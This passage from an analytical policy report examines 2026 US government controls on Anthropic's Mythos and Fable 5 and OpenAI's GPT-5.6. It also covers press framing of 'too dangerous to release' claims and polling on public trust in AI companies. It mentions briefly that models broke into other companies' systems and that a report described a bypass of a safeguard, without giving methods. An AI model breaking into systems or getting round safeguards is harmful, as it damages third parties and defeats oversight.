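Some people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto, involuntary preapproval system and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because the government acted after release and without clear rules.

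The administration responds that the order creates no licensing requirement, and that the Commerce Department used existing powers against a specific risk. Just Security noted that a mandatory licensing system would need a legal basis the order doesn't invoke, and predicted that courts would quickly block one. This supports the administration's description of the order, but not its description of how it has acted. The department controlled Anthropic's models under a different law, and a company that expects to need the government's goodwill may comply with a request that no court could enforce.

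Conner's argument is strong when applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic could not legally offer to foreign users without permission. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI might have agreed without the threat. A developer that refused a similar request without penalty would be good evidence against him, but there is no public example.

The missing rules would be a problem even under a truly voluntary system. Conner imagines officials secretly choosing one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's. He thinks Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law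 and based on technical facts.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finalized its voluntary tests by 3 August, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official said the government would discuss the tests with the companies, but did not say what measures it would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

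The framework's text stayed secret. On 2 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

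Conner listed what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions classified, since they could reveal methods of attack. It is harder to see why it must hide the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the appeal process.

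Companies have kept working closely with officials, for example on the joint review of applications for the highest tier of Mythos access and the December statement on cryptography. Neither case shows whether the companies acted under the framework, under separate promises or by choice.

### Access outside the United States

Organisations abroad had to depend first on Anthropic's choice of partners and then on Washington's approval as well.

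| Date in 2026 | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|
| April | UK AISI tests Mythos Preview, while most partners are American |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations across more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Foreign employees of listed organisations can use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, but foreign partners still await Mythos 5 |
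| July | Anthropic begins offering Mythos 5 abroad, but large British banks have no date for it |
| September | Mythos 5.1 goes first to vetted US organisations |

The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, so foreign partners presumably kept access to that older model. Axios still reported that losing the newer models hurt allies' cyber capabilities. British government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Britain's largest banks were still asking for a model to defend themselves with.

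Both models were unavailable on 25 June, when the European Systemic Risk Board adopted its warning and asked for timely access for the EU. The June order had shown that a foreign government could cancel access overnight, so the Board had reason to want a firmer arrangement than admission to a company's programme. But an American promise of access would not fully solve the problem if a later Commerce Secretary could withdraw it just as quickly.

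An article in Tech Policy Press argued that few foreign businesses will want to rely heavily on models that can be "unplugged overnight", and that few governments will trust the National Security Agency to certify AI systems for them. Isaac Harris, who directs a nonprofit focused on AI and national security, told Reuters that it was unclear how Washington would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5. A control based on nationality could delay foreign users' access to this level of skill by about five months, but it also delayed foreign defenders.

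### Does government action confirm the danger?

The government's decision to shut down models is some evidence, though not proof, that they were dangerous. Opposition to AI regulation was a cornerstone of the administration's agenda, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted, and officials are more convincing when they act against their own policy. The limit on GPT-5.6 also weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon.

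The details of the June order suggest the opposite. The government acted on a report about a safeguard, not on a new measurement of what the models could do, and Anthropic found that older models could do everything in that report. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own experts gave little support to the shutdown.

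CAISI's own statements would be better evidence. But in a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI later published a joint assessment with its British counterpart, but it covered a Chinese model.

The order therefore adds very little to AISI's published tests as evidence of capability. Three things would change that:

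- a technical evaluation, dated before 12 June, showing that the bypass gave attackers skills they could not get from models already on sale
- scores for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the government's classified test
- a record of the government treating every model above the same threshold alike

The shutdown does not prove that the models were dangerous. If it did, lifting the controls would prove that they had become safe in 18 days, although the main technical change Anthropic described was one new classifier aimed at one technique.

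### Did the warnings invite the controls?

The opposite inference is that Anthropic brought the controls on itself. It had spent two months saying publicly that such a model could do severe damage in the wrong hands, and the government then tried to prevent foreign access to the model. Conner traces the executive order directly to the Mythos announcement. Mayer Brown doubted parts of the legal case but thought the models' reported offensive skills gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis in the public record, much of which Anthropic had written.

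Officials would probably have learned what the models could do without a public warning. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and AISI published its own results within a week of the April announcement. Amazon's report directly triggered the June order. OpenAI had mocked Anthropic's warnings but still had to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that a developer could not avoid controls by sounding less alarmed.

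Even in its statement objecting to the government's action, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. The government used a power of this kind without the published rules and legal process Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic was the first company harmed. This fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture.

Internal records could largely settle whether Anthropic's warnings helped cause the order. The warnings probably did if the officials who drafted the June letter relied on the company's announcements. If they relied on classified tests and Amazon's report, a company that had publicized the same model's dangers less would probably have received the same letter.

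## What the press and the public made of the claims

Most people who heard about Mythos probably heard about it in the news, not from Anthropic's own documents, so their reactions depended partly on how journalists shortened the claim.

### From Anthropic's sentence to the headlines

Anthropic wrote in its system card of 7 April that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it "to decide not to make [the model] generally available". Three headlines from that spring and the opening of Davies's Euronews article used different wording.

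| Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Fortune headline | A "step change" in capabilities |
| 14 April | Euronews headline | Washington and Wall Street are "worked up" |
| 14 April | First sentence of the Euronews article | "too dangerous to release to the public, the company says" |
| April | Fortune headline about the share sale | "too-dangerous-to-release AI model" |

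Fortune's March headline quoted the company. Davies's headline described only the reaction, but the first sentence used stronger wording and attributed it to Anthropic. When Fortune later wrote about the share sale, it used the phrase as an adjective without attributing it to anyone.

The phrase is a defensible summary of Anthropic's warning, but it leaves out the partners' access and the hope of a wider release later. Someone who read only the phrase could easily think the company had withheld the model from everyone permanently.

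Some coverage was more restrained. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that Anthropic said the model's abilities "could accelerate" the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Manx Radio reported remarks that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had made to Sky News. He called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and told organisations to act with "10 times urgency". Manx Radio's headline mentioned only this warning, but Horne also said he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more flaws without finding new kinds of attack.

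In the first sentence of Axios's November report on unreleased models, Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed the models "can be safely released". The headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", and the title for shared links said that employees "fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release". The headline's "ever" is the most important change, because Mills also reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Both titles also omitted "many".

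### The GPT-2 story returns

On 8 April, the day after the Mythos launch, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, revived the dispute over GPT-2 by linking to a 2019 Slate article. The post, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026), drew more than two dozen comments in under two hours. One commenter thought the headline was new and had "a minor conniption until I saw the year".

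Several commenters called such warnings a marketing strategy. One thought a model stays too dangerous to release only until a competitor releases a better one. Another suspected that OpenAI had used danger as a pretext to stop publishing its models and keep a commercial advantage. A third raised an objection that applies even if the warning is true, saying they could not understand how a company could believe its product must be locked away and still build it as fast as possible.

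Others defended the caution. One said OpenAI was right to pause in 2019 because GPT-2 was the first sign of how much such models would change. Another pointed out that OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model's weights, so the case was "not equivalent" to Mythos. The difference matters because OpenAI could not have taken the weights back once it had published them.

Some prominent researchers were also sceptical. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

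These are examples of arguments people made, not a measure of how many people agreed. Hacker News users know far more about software than most people, and only those who cared enough to comment are visible.

### How many people had heard of Anthropic

There is little direct evidence of whether the public believed Anthropic, partly because many people barely knew the company. Caltech surveyed 2,187 American registered voters between 13 and 20 March and found that 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI.

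The governor of the Bank of England had already warned publicly about Mythos when the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinion of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, two weeks after the model's launch. *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that 50% were not familiar with him and another 24% had no view either way, while 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably.

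Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of adults said they had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Recognising a product is different from recognising its company or chief executive, so these figures do not show whether Mythos made Anthropic better known. However, they suggest that about half of Americans were unlikely to have a considered opinion of the company's claims about Mythos.

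### Trust in AI companies and their warnings

The closest survey results concern trust in AI companies and the sincerity of their leaders. Verasight asked two relevant questions in June. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described another, which the research company Public First asked for Politico in September. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on trust in the leaders of AI companies.

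| Survey in 2026 | American adults surveyed | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 | Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 | What are AI companies' proposals for regulation mainly designed to do? | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |
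| Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | Do AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it? | They genuinely believe it, about 50%; it is marketing, 26% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | National sample | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |

Verasight's first question probably referred to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because the US government had shut off both models six days earlier. Most people declined to choose between the government and Anthropic, and those who did choose preferred the government by about two to one. In June, the government was treating the models as a danger, while Anthropic was arguing that they were safe enough to sell. People who sided with the government may therefore still have believed Anthropic's April warning, and may have taken it more seriously than Anthropic now seemed to.

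The second question is closer to the charge that companies use fear to win favourable rules. Far more respondents suspected self-interest than public spirit, though a third were unsure. But the question was about proposals for regulation, rather than warnings about a particular model.

Public First's question about marketing is the closest to the argument over Mythos. Roughly twice as many people thought AI leaders were sincere as thought they were advertising. However, the question was about extinction, a much larger claim than one about software flaws. It also measured whether people thought the leaders were sincere, not whether they thought the leaders were right. The survey ran just after Amodei had called for slower AI development and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him, so respondents may have been judging that campaign.

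Quinnipiac found much less trust than Public First's result might suggest. If both results hold for the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings and still don't trust them. These views are compatible, because a person can believe that a chief executive fears a product and doubt that the executive will handle it well.

A survey that did mention Mythos covered only cybersecurity professionals. The British security company CybaVerse questioned 141 of them at a London trade show in June. *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that about nine in ten expected advanced AI systems "like" Mythos to increase cyber risk, though its headline names only Mythos. CybaVerse sells protection against cyberattacks, and visitors to a trade show are not a random sample of the profession. The result is also weak evidence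 about Anthropic's honesty, because a model can increase risk and still be less remarkable than its maker says.

### What general surveys add

General surveys of attitudes to AI provide useful background, but they do not measure belief in a particular claim. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. People can give the first answer for reasons unrelated to hacking. A Minnesota truck driver in the story was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

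Many Americans worry about the kind of harm Anthropic described. In Verasight's June survey, 51% were very concerned about AI being used for large cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids or other critical infrastructure. That was the highest figure for any of the six dangers listed, though biological and chemical weapons came close at 48%. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

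Neither result shows that the Mythos announcement caused the concern. To show that, a survey would have to ask the same question before and after April. Quinnipiac did so with a broader question and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll published on 30 March, eight days before the launch. The Mythos news may have had no lasting effect on this attitude, or other news may have offset its effect.

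Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, too early to capture any reaction to Mythos. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% in 2025 to 27%, but many other events during that year could also explain the drop.

Support for outside checks is much clearer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and mentions the Mythos restriction as background. Respondents preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. This does not show whether they believed Anthropic's claim, because people who trust the company's warning and people who think it is exaggerated both have reason to want an outside check.

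### Headlines about the surveys

Journalists sometimes changed the meaning of poll results as well. In the September poll for Politico, 17% of Americans called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%.

The Express Tribune reported in its headline that a majority saw a risk, which matches the answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described an estimate of risk as fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the strongest wording, although only 37% had rated the risk higher than moderate. People can also think a disaster fairly likely without feeling terrified. Landymore added that the public was by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the pollsters did not ask whether people's fears came from those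 leaders.

Another poll suggests that the link between perceived risk and alarm can be weak. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is too strong for people who ranked two other issues higher. Still, many of them evidently did not treat extinction as an urgent political problem, so agreeing with a frightening statement in a survey may have little effect on what people do.

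### How to measure belief in a warning

Answers to survey questions about AI can depend heavily on the choices offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning local data centres, 57% chose a ban over data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% chose it over data centres with AI safety rules. In Verasight's survey, 81% said the federal government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system, but the question had no "not sure" option. When Verasight included that option in a question about who should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose it.

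An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the question. Verasight ran one on a different subject, a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It randomly told about half the respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the others only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. With about 845 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment also concerned a politician's proposal, so we can't infer from it how people react when a company warns about its own product.

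The same method would work for restricted-release claims. Researchers could give three random groups the same description of an AI model that finds software flaws. They would tell the first group nothing more, the second that the developer limits access because it fears misuse, and the third that it does so because the model is expensive to run. All three would then rate how powerful the model is and how much they trust the developer. Access is equally scarce in the second and third cases, so if the second group rated the model as more powerful than the third did, the warning itself would be working as an advertisement. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take about 1,600 people per group.

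Researchers could remind half of each group about GPT-2 before describing the new model, to test whether repeated alarms make people less likely to believe the next one. A reminder in a survey is much weaker than years of warnings, so a small effect would not prove that false alarms do little to reduce belief in practice.

An ordinary poll could measure what people think of the Mythos claim itself. Pollsters would tell respondents that Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview, citing the model's hacking skills, and ask whether they had heard about this before. They would then ask whether the danger was real, exaggerated for publicity, or both, with "don't know" as a fourth answer. Pollsters would need to report separately the answers of those who already knew about the restriction, because the others would be judging a claim they had only just heard.
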